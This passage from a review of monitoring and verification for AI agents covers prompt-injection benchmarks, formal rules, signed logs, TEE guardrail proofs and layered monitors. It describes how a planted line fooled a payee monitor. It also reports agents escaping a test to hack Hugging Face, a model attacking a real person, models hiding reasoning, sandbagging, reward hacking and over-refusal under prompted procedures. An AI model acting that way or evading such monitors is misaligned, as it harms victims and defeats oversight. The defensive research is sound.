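The rules flagged the last step in 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%). The main AgentDojo analysis used runs of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with no defences. The rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%), but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In about half of the successful attacks, the alarm came before the final harmful call. In another 18%, it came at that call, when a gateway could still block it.

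The monitor software is unlikely to have caused the errors, because four monitors, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same 347 STAC chains. Some errors arose because the program misclassified tools. At first, it treated any tool with "ack", for "acknowledge", in its name as an approval. This included "Slack", so inviting someone to Slack counted as an approval for everything the agent did afterwards. Correcting this and a similar error raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%.

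In banking, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, there would be about 790 false alarms for each attack. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the generic rules may help select cases for human review but can't be used for automatic blocking. However, 790 false alarms per attack would be far too many for a busy accounts department to review.

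### Why the rules could not tell fraud from work

The rules flagged so many harmless runs because the traces contained almost no approvals. None of the 6,899 GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo had one. The user gives one instruction at the start and never speaks again, so they can't approve anything. A rule that requires an approval then flags every risky action, and a simple list of forbidden words would have given the same results. The traces in both benchmarks also lack timestamps, so the researchers could test time windows only on logs they wrote themselves.

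This diagnosis is fair, so the headline figures are little evidence about the value of temporal logic. Approvals do appear in some other agent traces. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to ask before it changes anything. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before such a change. But τ-bench contains no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure how many the rules would catch.

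The AgentDojo traces do contain enough information for a rule about payees. The researchers describe two banking runs in which the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, retrieves past transactions and sends money. In the legitimate run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number appears in the past transactions. In the attack, it goes to a number that appears only in the text of an email. A rule that flags only payments to unknown payees distinguishes the two. For the banking runs, they obtained:

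| Rules applied | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All five generic rules | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Only the generic rule on payments | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Only the rule on unknown payees | 70.0% | 24.0% |

The percentages for harmless runs are imprecise because they come from only about 25 runs. The improvement is still well supported, because in 700 harmless banking runs by a range of models, replacing the generic payment rule with the payee rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

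A rate of 24% would still be a heavy burden for an accounts department. Some of these alarms may be for genuine payees the agent has not paid before, and no rule based on past payments can distinguish a new supplier from a thief. ContrAgent did much better on AgentDojo, where, in replays of runs by 22 models, it cut the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% and blocked only 0.8% of useful work. However, Xiao and colleagues took the list of legitimate recipients partly from the benchmark's own solutions to each task. A company with a complete and current supplier register would have a similar list for payments, but probably not for every email its agent sends.

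### A history that the attacker can write

A rule that checks for known payees is only as reliable as the source of the monitor's list. In the replay study, the monitor treated an account number as known if it had appeared earlier in the trace in a field labelled as a sender or recipient. An attacker can write such a field into an email. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each run that the payee rule had flagged, naming the attacker's account in the format of a bank record. The monitor then accepted 94% of the 403 payments. A similar line made it accept 99% of 203 emails to attackers' addresses. The added line only had to change the monitor's result, because the model had already made the harmful call.

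The researchers fixed the rule by treating a value as trusted only if it comes from the response to a lookup that the agent actually made. After this change, none of the planted lines worked, and the rates of detected attacks and false alarms stayed the same. The two versions of the rule gave identical results on traces without planted lines, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed the weakness.

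The accounts department would also have to specify which lookups count, because reading the inbox is a tool call too, and its response includes whatever the thief has written. Having the monitor query the supplier register itself is safer, as Agent-C does with the shop's records. Neither method helps if the thief has changed the register.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for every event, including the time, the source of each value, an approval number, and the state before and after the action. They argue that this adds little overhead, because the surrounding program has all this information when it executes a call.

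### Who writes the rules, and in what language?

A monitor can't enforce a condition that the policy's author left out, so *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) treats the policy's correctness as a separate responsibility of its author. The 24-hour rule for the accounts agent, for example, doesn't limit repeat payments. After one approval of £4,000 to a genuine supplier, the agent could pay the supplier £4,000 five times that day, and each payment would satisfy the formula. To prevent this, the department would have to tie each approval to an invoice number and allow only one payment per invoice.

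Companies write most of their rules in ordinary language. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) cites earlier research that found translating them by hand into rules a computer can enforce to be laborious, expensive and prone to error. Language models have made it much cheaper. In *ActPlane* (2026), which enforces rules on agents through the operating system, a model translated 607 written policies in 34 minutes for about 3 cents each, compared with an estimated $11 each for a software engineer. All the translations compiled, which shows that they were valid rules but not that they matched the policies' intended meaning, so two further models checked all 607 and people reviewed a random sample of 100.

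Even experts can leave out part of a rule when they translate it into a formula. The shop in the Agent-C tests allows refunds to the original payment method or to a gift card that the customer already has. The formula that Kamath and colleagues present as a faithful translation accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". Unless another rule or the refund tool checks who owns the card, this would allow a refund to somebody else's gift card.

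Ambiguous wording causes further errors. "Large payments need prior approval", for example, doesn't specify which payments are large, who may approve them or how long the approval lasts. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that such wording can produce incomplete or wrong rules, and that a simple rule language may be unable to express time limits.

Several methods look for mistakes in a policy before it goes into use. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* checks that every written requirement has at least one formal rule and that the rules don't contradict each other. Xiao and colleagues translate each formula back into English for a person to read. In MENTOR, one model writes the rules while another invents example runs and labels them as compliant or not. A program then looks for disagreements between the rules and the labels, and the models revise one or the other until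 no disagreements remain or they reach a fixed limit.

The example runs are probably the most useful of these for the accounts department, because its staff could judge them without learning logic. But if both models misread the manual in the same way, they will agree on the wrong rule. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove the translation correct. Their method also needed a strong model for this step, and compliance fell with weaker ones.

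### Permitted calls that do harm

A correct policy can still permit harmful calls. For example, the accounts agent may be allowed to email any registered supplier, and one of those emails might contain a competitor's prices. The tool, the recipient and the order of calls all comply with the policy, and only the text is harmful. In about 29% of the STAC cases, the harm lay in content of this kind, which Kekatos and colleagues consider undetectable by rules about the structure of a trace.

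In 82% of the remaining attacks in ContrAgent's AgentDojo test, the agent made no malicious tool call. The hidden text only distracted it from its task or influenced its written answer. In the other 18%, the agent made a harmful call in which every value was legitimate.

The evidence is mixed on how well rules detect unsafe behaviour. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 safe and unsafe agent records, the five generic rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent caught 87% of the unsafe records and that 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. ContrAgent can also search for patterns in the text that the model reads and writes, which may account for part of the difference. But its rules came from R-Judge's own list of risks, so it would probably do less well on records from elsewhere. Judging the meaning of unfamiliar text requires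 a different kind of monitor, usually another model.

### What the rules cost in useful work

Rules can also stop an agent from doing its job. Xiao and colleagues compared several ways of making Gemini 2.5 Flash follow the written procedures of seven kinds of organisation, including a bank, a hotel and a library:

| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
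| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure included in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent's formal rules | 90% | 98% |

With the procedure in the prompt, the agent refused many tasks it should have done, and it refused more of them as the procedures grew longer. It completed only 18% of the permitted tasks that involved ten or more constraints. The formal rules avoided most of this loss because they blocked only the calls that broke a rule. However, the procedures in this benchmark are unusually explicit, with numerical thresholds and a fixed structure of conditions. Two of the three researchers also work for Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent is based on.

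A refusal alone may not help the agent find a permitted way to finish its task. Anand and colleagues observed agents repeating the same blocked call. MENTOR therefore returns the rule the agent broke and a suggested call that would make progress. If the accounts agent tried to pay before looking up the supplier, it would receive the relevant sentence of the manual and a suggestion to do the lookup first.

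They measured how often an agent completed a task correctly in all five attempts, using a benchmark they designed. On one set of tasks, the open model Gemma 4 did so in 51% of cases without supervision, 72% with MENTOR and 28% with DynaGuard. MENTOR's benefit varied a lot between models and tasks. On a set of retail tasks, it raised the figure for GPT-5.4 mini from 21% to 40%, but for Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 23% to 26%.

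## Can an operator prove which checks and tools actually ran?

Suppose the company's insurer covers the stolen £4,000 only if a payee check ran on every payment before it went out. The company claims that the check ran but wrongly approved the payment because of the thief's email. The insurer suspects that the accounts staff had switched the check off during a busy week. The company hands over a log with the entry "payee check: passed", but the log is stored on the company's own server, where an administrator could have added that entry after the theft.

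### A guardrail inside protected hardware

A guardrail is a program that inspects an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls and blocks those it judges unsafe. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, propose a way for a developer to prove that a particular guardrail ran while keeping the agent itself secret:

1. The developer publishes the code of a wrapper, a program that contains the guardrail and its settings. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through it.
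2. The developer loads the wrapper into a TEE, which records its hash, m.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent. The TEE doesn't measure the agent, so the developer never has to reveal its prompts.
4. When a user sends an input x, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail and obtains a response r.
5. The wrapper computes d = Hash(x, r), and the TEE signs a document containing m and d.
6. The user checks the signature, compares m with the hash of the published wrapper, and recomputes d from the input and response.

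The value d is a commitment that ties the document to this exchange. Without it, the developer could attach the same genuine document to any response. If all three checks succeed, the user knows that the published wrapper produced this response, and anyone can read in the wrapper's code that it always applies the guardrail. The insurer could check such a document for the £4,000 payment long after the theft, without the company's help.

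Jin and colleagues built the system for the open-source agent OpenClaw, using Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE. They simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code, a byte of the signed document, or the response. The user's checks detected the change in all 210 trials. This result mainly confirms that they implemented the hashes and signatures correctly.

Running inside the TEE made responses 25% to 38% slower and the guardrails 28% to 30% slower. Producing the signed document added about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds. The enclave also needs a larger machine, which costs $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. That is 18.5 times as much, but still less than $5 a day.

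Jin and colleagues warn against treating the proof as evidence of safety, mainly because guardrails make mistakes. In their tests, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. The system would have issued a valid proof for every unsafe example that the guardrail missed. Since the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test different wordings against it until one gets through. A flaw in the wrapper might also let the unmeasured agent run commands inside the TEE and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest reducing this risk by limiting the private part to prompts, with no executable code. Users also have to trust Amazon to measure the wrapper correctly and protect the signing keys.

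In these experiments, the wrapper called Llama Guard 3 through an outside service. The proof therefore covered the program that requested the verdict and acted on it, but not the computation that produced the verdict. The wrapper can confirm it has reached the genuine service, but users still have to trust that service to run the right model. A payee check wouldn't have this problem, because it is an ordinary program that can run entirely inside the wrapper.

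### Signing the plan and every decision

An agent may call its model and tools dozens of times before it produces a response. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) describe a system that signs each of these steps. They designed it for the EU AI Act's regulatory sandboxes, which are controlled environments where companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision before release. The agent runs on a TDX virtual machine with an H100 GPU, the same kind of hardware as the accounts department's protected server.

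Before the agent reads anything from outside, a planner model turns the user's prompt into an ordered list of expected tool calls, including their arguments. KNOX combines this list with the other rules for the run, such as when it must stop, and signs the result together with the prompt so that nobody can substitute a more permissive policy later. A second model, the executor, carries out the task. For each model call, KNOX signs a hash of the weights, the input and the output.

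When the executor proposes a tool call, a monitor compares its hash with the hash of the next call on the list. If they differ, the monitor blocks the call. It signs the proposed call, the expected call, the rules it applied and its verdict. A regulator can therefore see both what the agent tried to do and what it did. By contrast, the log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* contains only allowed actions. KNOX links all its records by hashes, so one hardware signature, which takes about 4 milliseconds, covers the whole run.

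Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX with simulated versions of 333 tools. The monitor blocked every tool call that deviated from the plan and allowed every call that followed it, as one would expect from an exact comparison of hashes. The other rules were a harder test:

- **Requests to the operating system.** A tool can open a file or a network connection without going through the monitor. In 100 test cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of the forbidden requests. With filters in the operating system, KNOX prevented all of them.
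- **Privacy law.** A language model judged whether disclosures of personal data complied with European data-protection law or US health-privacy law. For two of the three executor models, KNOX blocked every unlawful disclosure, and for the third it blocked 82%. It allowed 90% to 96% of the lawful ones.

The signature on a privacy verdict proves which model produced it and what information that model received, but the verdict can still be wrong. The checks and signatures together added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the overhead of the protected hardware.

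The exact plan would be a serious problem for the accounts agent. If a manager asks it to pay this week's invoices, the planner can't know the payees or amounts before the agent has read the invoices, so KNOX would block the genuine payments along with the thief's. Duddu and colleagues accept some unnecessary blocking in a sandbox, where regulators can use the share of blocked actions as evidence. A company that needs to pay its suppliers would be less tolerant. The simulated tools in the experiments returned placeholder responses, so the results provide little evidence about how often this problem would arise in real tasks.

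The hardware evidence also doesn't prove that KNOX installed the operating-system filters. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose adding the filters to the machine's measurements. Yet they claim that a verifier could confirm that the kernel had enforced a ban on network access, for example after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Without the proposed change, the verifier could confirm only that the signed policy contained the ban.

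### Comparing an agent's activity with its job

*Attestation is All You Need* describes AEGIS, a system that monitors agents on research computing clusters, where many users share files and machines. It is unrelated to the gateway of the same name that blocks tool calls. For each job, the system creates a signed profile of the folders, network addresses, tools and data volumes that the job needs. A probe in each machine's operating system records when the agent opens files, reads or writes data, connects to a network or starts a program. Every second, software on the machine bundles and signs these observations and sends them to a central verifier, which compares them with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, the system slows the job down, removes its access to files, suspends it or terminates it.

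The verifier also checks for cooperation between agents. Suppose one hijacked agent copies confidential data into a shared folder and another reads the copy and sends it out. The verifier raises an alarm because the second agent read what the first had just written, even though each may appear to be doing its own job.

The researchers ran four kinds of attack three times each, and AEGIS detected all of them, with a median delay of about half a second. The delay depends on the reporting interval, which was one second, and the researchers launched each attack halfway through it. By the time AEGIS raised the alarm, the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes, enough for a password or a bank account number. Checking the evidence used about 0.04% of the processor's time. In stress tests that only opened or read files, the probe slowed these operations by 24% and 28%.

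AEGIS raised no alarms on 42 harmless actions in a separate simulated test. Even if these actions were a random sample of normal work, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%.

The fraudulent payment would probably fit the accounts agent's profile. AEGIS would detect the agent connecting to the bank, as the agent's job requires, but could not read the account number inside the encrypted request.

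The design also assumes that the cluster's operating system, job scheduler and evidence-collecting software are trustworthy. The people who run the cluster therefore get useful evidence about agents they don't trust. But they could also fabricate that evidence, because the signatures don't rely on independent hardware, so an outsider who distrusts them can't depend on it.

### Altered entries and missing entries

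KNOX, ATI and AEGIS all protect their records with a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it. For example, suppose the accounts agent makes three payments, of £30, £4,000 and £250. A toy rule replaces the real hash function. It multiplies the previous value by 3, adds the amount, divides the total by 997 and keeps the remainder. The chain starts at 0.

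| Log | Value after entry 1 | Value after entry 2 | Value after entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: £30, £4,000, £250 | 30 | 102 | 556 |
| Second amount changed to £400 | 30 | 490 | 723 |
| Second entry deleted | 30 | 340 | none |

Suppose the company sent the insurer a signed copy of the final value, 556, on the day of the payments. If somebody later changes or deletes the £4,000 entry, the chain ends at 723 or 340, and the insurer knows that the log is not the original. In practice, the company must use a real hash function because the toy rule is easy to cheat. For instance, changing £4,000 to £4,997 would leave every value the same.

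Suppose an old script with its own bank password paid out another £900 that afternoon without writing a log entry. The log still contains three entries, the chain still ends at 556 and the signature is still valid. The insurer can't discover the fourth payment from the log, however strong the hash function is.

The insurer also needs to receive the final value before anyone has a reason to change the log. If the company holds the signing key and hasn't sent the value to anyone, it can change the entry, recompute the chain and sign 723 instead.

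*AIVS* (Stone, 2026), an internet draft that expired in September 2026, proposed a standard format for agent logs. Each entry's hash covers its number, the session, the type of action, the tool's name, the cost, the time and the previous hash, but not the tool's inputs or outputs. The payee's account number is an input, so the company could replace it and the chain would still pass the check. Only changes to the hashed fields are detectable, although Stone claims that changes to any field are. Adding the inputs and outputs to the hash would be an easy fix.

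AIVS also makes the signature optional. Anyone who edits an unsigned log can recompute the hashes, so the paper's claim that the chain reveals tampering without a signature is too optimistic. Stone acknowledges that a malicious agent could invent actions and still produce a valid chain, and that the times and the public key are only the log producer's own claims. Each log comes with a program for checking it, but an insurer should use its own copy, because the company could supply one that always reports success.

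KNOX has stronger protection against forged entries, but an operator might still be able to erase the record of an entire run. The hardware signs the record at the end of the run, and a crash or forced shutdown before then discards everything in memory. An operator who controls the physical machine could therefore switch it off after an embarrassing tool call, leaving no signed record of an email or payment that might already have gone out. To notice the gap, an outsider would need an independent way to know that the run had taken place.

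### Accounting for everything a chip does

Missing records are an even bigger problem in arms control, where a state might run forbidden AI workloads and simply not report them. In a RAND working paper that has not yet had formal peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discuss workload certificates as one possible remedy. A workload certificate is a statement, signed by an AI chip, of how the chip produced a result, for example which model generated a text from which input. They call a set of certificates comprehensive if the operator can neither delete one nor avoid creating it. They suggest four ways to reveal a withheld certificate:

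- **A stored count.** The chip counts its certificates in protected storage. If the count is four and the operator hands over three, one is missing.
- **Powered memory.** The chip keeps the certificates in memory and proves that it has had power continuously since it last started.
- **Compute accounting.** Each certificate states how much computing time the work took, and the inspector compares the sum with the total time the chips were in use. For example, 1,000 chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If the certificates cover only 650,000, the operator has to explain the other 70,000.
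- **Offline licensing.** The chip limits its own functions unless it regularly receives confirmation that the inspector has its certificates.

Compute accounting suits the workloads that Baker and colleagues have in mind, which use thousands of chips for months. It would miss a single payment decision, which takes a few seconds, but a stored count could reveal that decision. None of the four methods would reveal the £900 payment, because the old script runs on an ordinary computer without an AI model. Comprehensive certificates can account for everything the model does, but they don't cover other uses of the company's bank password.

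The hardware requirements are demanding. Every AI chip has to run the approved system software all the time, so secure boot must be impossible to disable without leaving traces. Each chip also needs a signing key that its owner can't read or overwrite. The software has to detect model weights and training data in memory even if the operator disguises them. Chips must also check that the others in their cluster run the same software, because otherwise an unapproved chip could exchange data with them without leaving a record.

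Limited workload certificates already exist, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough to support comprehensive ones. Individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken leading companies' hardware protections. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing 4 million H100 GPUs at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that intercept traffic between chips or measure their power use, as well as whistleblower programmes and staff interviews.

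### What the tool did with the request

Even a complete log of tool calls mostly records requests. If an accounts agent asks a tool to look up a supplier's account number, the log entry doesn't prove which program answered or what else that program did with the request.

One safeguard is to pin the tool by recording the approved version and refusing any other. In the ATI simulation, the researchers replaced a web-search tool with a poisoned version, and pinning raised the share of these attacks that failed from 81% to 100%. However, ATI identifies the tool by its module and function names. A poisoned version that kept both names would presumably pass, so a hash of the code would be safer.

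A hash doesn't help when the code runs on somebody else's server. In VentureBeat, the engineer Nik Kale describes how the software on the server can start copying customers' data weeks after the tool's publisher signs a legitimate version. The signature remains valid because the signed package hasn't changed.

Kale proposes a proxy for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The proxy makes three checks each time the agent calls a tool:

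- The tool must be the one whose specification the agent accepted earlier. This catches a server that advertises one set of tools and then provides another.
- While the tool runs, it may connect only to network addresses on a declared list, called an endpoint allow-list. If a currency converter contacts any other address, the proxy stops it.
- The response must have the declared format.

He estimates that the lighter checks would add less than 10 milliseconds per call but reports no measurements. He recommends starting with the allow-list, which seems sensible because it limits where a compromised tool can send data. But the proxy can enforce the list only if it can observe the tool's network connections, and it probably can't when another company hosts the tool. A tool can also misuse a permitted address.

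A supplier lookup that returned the thief's account number in the correct format would still pass all three checks. Kale also regards malicious tool descriptions as a high remaining risk. A description may contain an instruction to prefer the tool it describes over all others, and the agent's model receives that instruction with the rest of its input.

A receipt signed by the tool could provide evidence of what happened after the request. Suppose the bank signs a receipt for every payment, listing the payee, the amount, the time and a hash of the request. The company can't forge the bank's signature, so the insurer would have good evidence that the bank received this request and paid the money. By comparison, KNOX records the responses the executor received from its tools but doesn't verify their content.

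The company could withhold an inconvenient receipt, but the insurer would see a gap if the bank numbered each account's receipts consecutively. The insurer could also ask for a bank statement, which would include the £900 payment by the old script. This evidence is only as reliable as whoever runs the tool. A bank has little reason to invent payments, but a compromised supplier database could sign a receipt for the wrong account number.

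### Who should be persuaded by the evidence?

Duddu and colleagues argue that evidence should come from protected hardware, because a developer may be malicious and regulators therefore can't rely on its own reports. Their argument is a strong objection to logs that the operator signs with its own key, such as those in AIVS. The strictest version would be that only hardware-bound evidence can convince a party that distrusts the operator.

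Evidence should be judged mainly by whether the operator could have produced it alone, and special hardware is only one way to prevent that. Bank receipts need no such hardware, and they should persuade the insurer unless it suspects the bank of helping the company. Hardware can also fail, as the TEE.fail attack showed by extracting keys. KNOX does not cover physical attacks, and Duddu and colleagues write that its guarantees would apply once manufacturers have defended against the recent ones.

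Signed evidence may also make a weak check look better than it is. Kale compares signed tools to the HTTPS certificates of the early 2000s, which gave strong assurances about identity and integrity but did not show whether users should trust the website. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own system. In their example, the developer of a financial news agent bypasses the guardrail and then presents valid proofs alongside false advice.

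They recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers best practice, since most users can't judge a guardrail from its code. That would help, provided the community updates its recommendations as attackers find new weaknesses. Publishing the guardrail's measured error rates with the proof would also help. The insurer should ask how often the payee check fails as well as whether it ran. In the AgentDojo replay study, one planted line usually got a fraudulent payment past the first payee rule. A valid proof that such a rule had examined the £4,000 payment would support the company's insurance claim, but it would be poor evidence that the company had been protected.

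## Can a monitor recognise harmful conduct that no rule describes?

Formal rules mostly miss harm that depends only on what a text means, such as when the accounts agent emails a competitor's price list to a registered supplier. A monitor that judges conduct might notice this, but it will also make mistakes.

How well such a monitor can work depends partly on the system it watches. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. That other evidence comes from the reasoning the system writes down and the activations inside the model. The institute adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

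### Actions and outputs

According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier AI agent review the work of another. The operator writes a prompt describing the conduct to look for, adds the agent's task and trace, and asks the monitoring model for a suspicion score. A score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. With a lower threshold, the monitor catches more harm but also flags more harmless work.

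In the accounts department, such a monitor might notice that the stolen £4,000 went to an account number that appeared only in an email. It might also notice the price list, although its prompt did not mention price lists.

This flexibility is expensive. A monitor about as capable as the model it watches can add up to 100% to the cost of running that model, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest. A smaller monitor is cheaper but may be unable to interpret what the agent is doing.

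Action monitors make mistakes mainly because the same action can be right or wrong depending on facts outside the trace. For example, whether an accounts agent should act on an email asking it to update a supplier's bank details depends on whether the supplier really has changed banks. The monitor reads the same email, so a fraudulent one that fools the agent may fool the monitor too. Some misconduct is also hard to detect from actions. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, its answers look like those of a weaker model.

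According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI found that a coding agent usually provides its own explanation with its code, and that human reviewers tend to accept the intentions it states. The monitor can also become outdated when a developer installs a new model, because it keeps comparing the new model with the old one's habits until somebody updates the criteria.

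### Written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this chain of thought together with the actions. Suppose the accounts agent wrote, "The email tells me to use the new account and not to phone the supplier, so I'll pay now." The payment request contains only an amount and an account number, but the reasoning shows that the model took an order from a stranger.

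Building this monitor requires little more than adding the chain of thought to the monitoring model's input. The main drawback is the extra text to process, which can run to tens of thousands of words on a long task. The operator also needs access to the reasoning, which a customer who rents a model may not have.

OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* argues that, for most practical purposes, a model's written reasoning doesn't have to be an accurate account of how it reached its decision, as long as a monitor can infer the relevant facts about the model's conduct, such as whether an action will cause harm. The paper cites earlier work in which reading the reasoning helped to detect reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole in its training task to score well without doing the task properly. Reasoning can also reveal whether a model has detected that it is being tested, which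 its actions rarely reveal.

A monitor can probably use a model's reasoning to recognise harm that no rule describes, as long as it doesn't take that reasoning at face value. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes an AISI study of an incident in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned attack on a real target. The researchers gave the model evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model kept attacking and justified this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. In some cases it agreed that the attack would be harmful and then went ahead.

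A monitor that relied on these justifications might have classed the attack as an honest mistake. But the same text described an attack in progress, so a monitor that compared that text with the evidence available to the model would have been justified in raising an alarm.

Developers can also make this signal unreliable during training. If a model earns a lower reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, it may learn to leave out the revealing sentences and continue the misconduct. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms, and the developer might mistake this for better behaviour.

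### Activations and probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard method. The developer collects and labels examples of harmful and harmless text, runs the model on them and records the activations at one layer. The developer then uses logistic regression to find the weighting of the activations that best separates the two groups.

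If h is the list of activations, w the list of learned weightings and b a constant, the probe's estimate of the probability of harm is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In a toy model with two activations, let h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. A real probe does the same with thousands of activations.

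A probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. Tillman and Mossing also discuss more elaborate versions that may work better than the basic method but need more computation. One of them, which they call prompted probing, does the extra computation while the model is in use.

A probe learns whatever separates the harmful examples from the harmless ones in its training data, and this may not be harmfulness. If most of the harmful examples concerned bank transfers, the probe might flag every payment and miss the leaked price list. It also outputs a number without an explanation, so someone has to find out what was wrong. It works only on the model whose activations the developer recorded, so a new model needs a new probe. The accounts department couldn't build one for a rented model, because only the provider can read the activations.

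### Ten harmful runs in a million

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 agent runs, of which ten are harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It therefore raises 9 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

If p is the share of runs that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

P(harmful | alarm) = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

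With p = 0.00001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01, only 0.09% of alarms are real, or about one in 1,100. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, because the result depends heavily on how rare the harm is. Catching every harmful run would hardly change this percentage. Reducing the false-alarm rate matters far more. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 111,000.

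People can't review 10,000 alarms fast enough. According to Help Net Security, human reviewers at Anthropic get through roughly thirty summaries a week from the company's monitoring of its own coding agents. At that pace, 10,000 alarms would take more than six years.

The same monitor could still be useful to a small company. If the accounts agent makes 12,000 payments a year and one is fraudulent, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces about 120 false alarms, or ten a month. Staff could resolve most of them by phoning the supplier.

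Few error rates have been measured for current monitors, and those few are much too high for a large provider. In the KNOX experiments, the language model that judged disclosures of personal data wrongly blocked 4% to 10% of the lawful ones. At those rates, a million harmless runs would produce 40,000 to 100,000 false alarms.

In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. The second figure depends partly on how common unsafe examples were in the test, so it doesn't by itself show how often the classifier flagged safe examples. If half the examples were unsafe, it wrongly flagged about 38% of the safe ones.

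Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to demonstrate. By the 3/n bound, the provider would need around 333,000 independent harmless runs with no false alarms to show that the rate is low enough for half of the alarms to be real. Detection is hard to measure because real cases are rare. With only ten in a million runs, developers have to rely on staged misconduct, which may look different from real misconduct.

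### Cheap checks before expensive ones

Developers can reduce the number of false alarms by arranging monitors in layers. A cheap monitor screens every run, and more expensive ones examine only what the previous layer flagged. The following figures are invented, but they illustrate the arithmetic for the same million runs:

| Layer | Share of harmful runs flagged | Share of harmless runs flagged | Harmful runs remaining | Harmless runs remaining |
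|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 99% | 10% | 9.9 | 99,999 |
| Model reviewer | 95% | 1% | 9.4 | 1,000 |
| Investigating agent | 95% | 1% | 8.9 | 10 |

About 19 cases reach a person, and almost half of them are real. The model reviewer reads about 100,000 runs instead of a million. Even if each investigation costs fifty times as much as a review, the reviewer and the investigator together cost only about 15% as much as having the reviewer read every run. The January 2026 research digest reports a similar advantage in practice from combining probes with a separate classifier model, which greatly reduced the cost of monitoring and lowered the error rate.

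The probe in this example has a high false-alarm rate by design. It has to catch as many harmful runs as possible because later layers check only the runs it flags. Those layers can then dismiss the harmless ones.

The error rates assumed for the later layers are also optimistic, because a harmless run that the probe wrongly flagged may be unusually hard to judge. For example, a security engineer may really have asked the agent to attack a test server. If the model reviewer wrongly flagged 20% of these runs instead of 1%, the investigator would receive 20,000 harmless cases and pass 200 of them to people. Layers help most when they rely on different evidence, because they are then less likely to make the same mistakes.

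### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI described a system of this kind on 29 October 2026. It had expanded the system after its agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test in July and broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. NDTV Profit describes the design in detail, with layers numbered from 0 to 3.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which OpenAI has set to catch as many risks as possible, even if that causes some false alarms. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag to the next layer. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct.

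The sample is more likely to reveal a recurring gap in the probes than to catch a single harmful run. If the probes overlooked a kind of misconduct that occurred in 100 runs, the sample would have an over 99% chance (1 − 0.95^100) of including at least one of them. If the misconduct occurred in only one run, the chance would be 5%. The model reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. In the example of a million runs, the sample would also add about 45,000 runs to the reviewer's work.

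**Layer 1** is a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It checks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. The most advanced reinforcement-learning runs (training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts) skip the probes and go straight to this layer, as does the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

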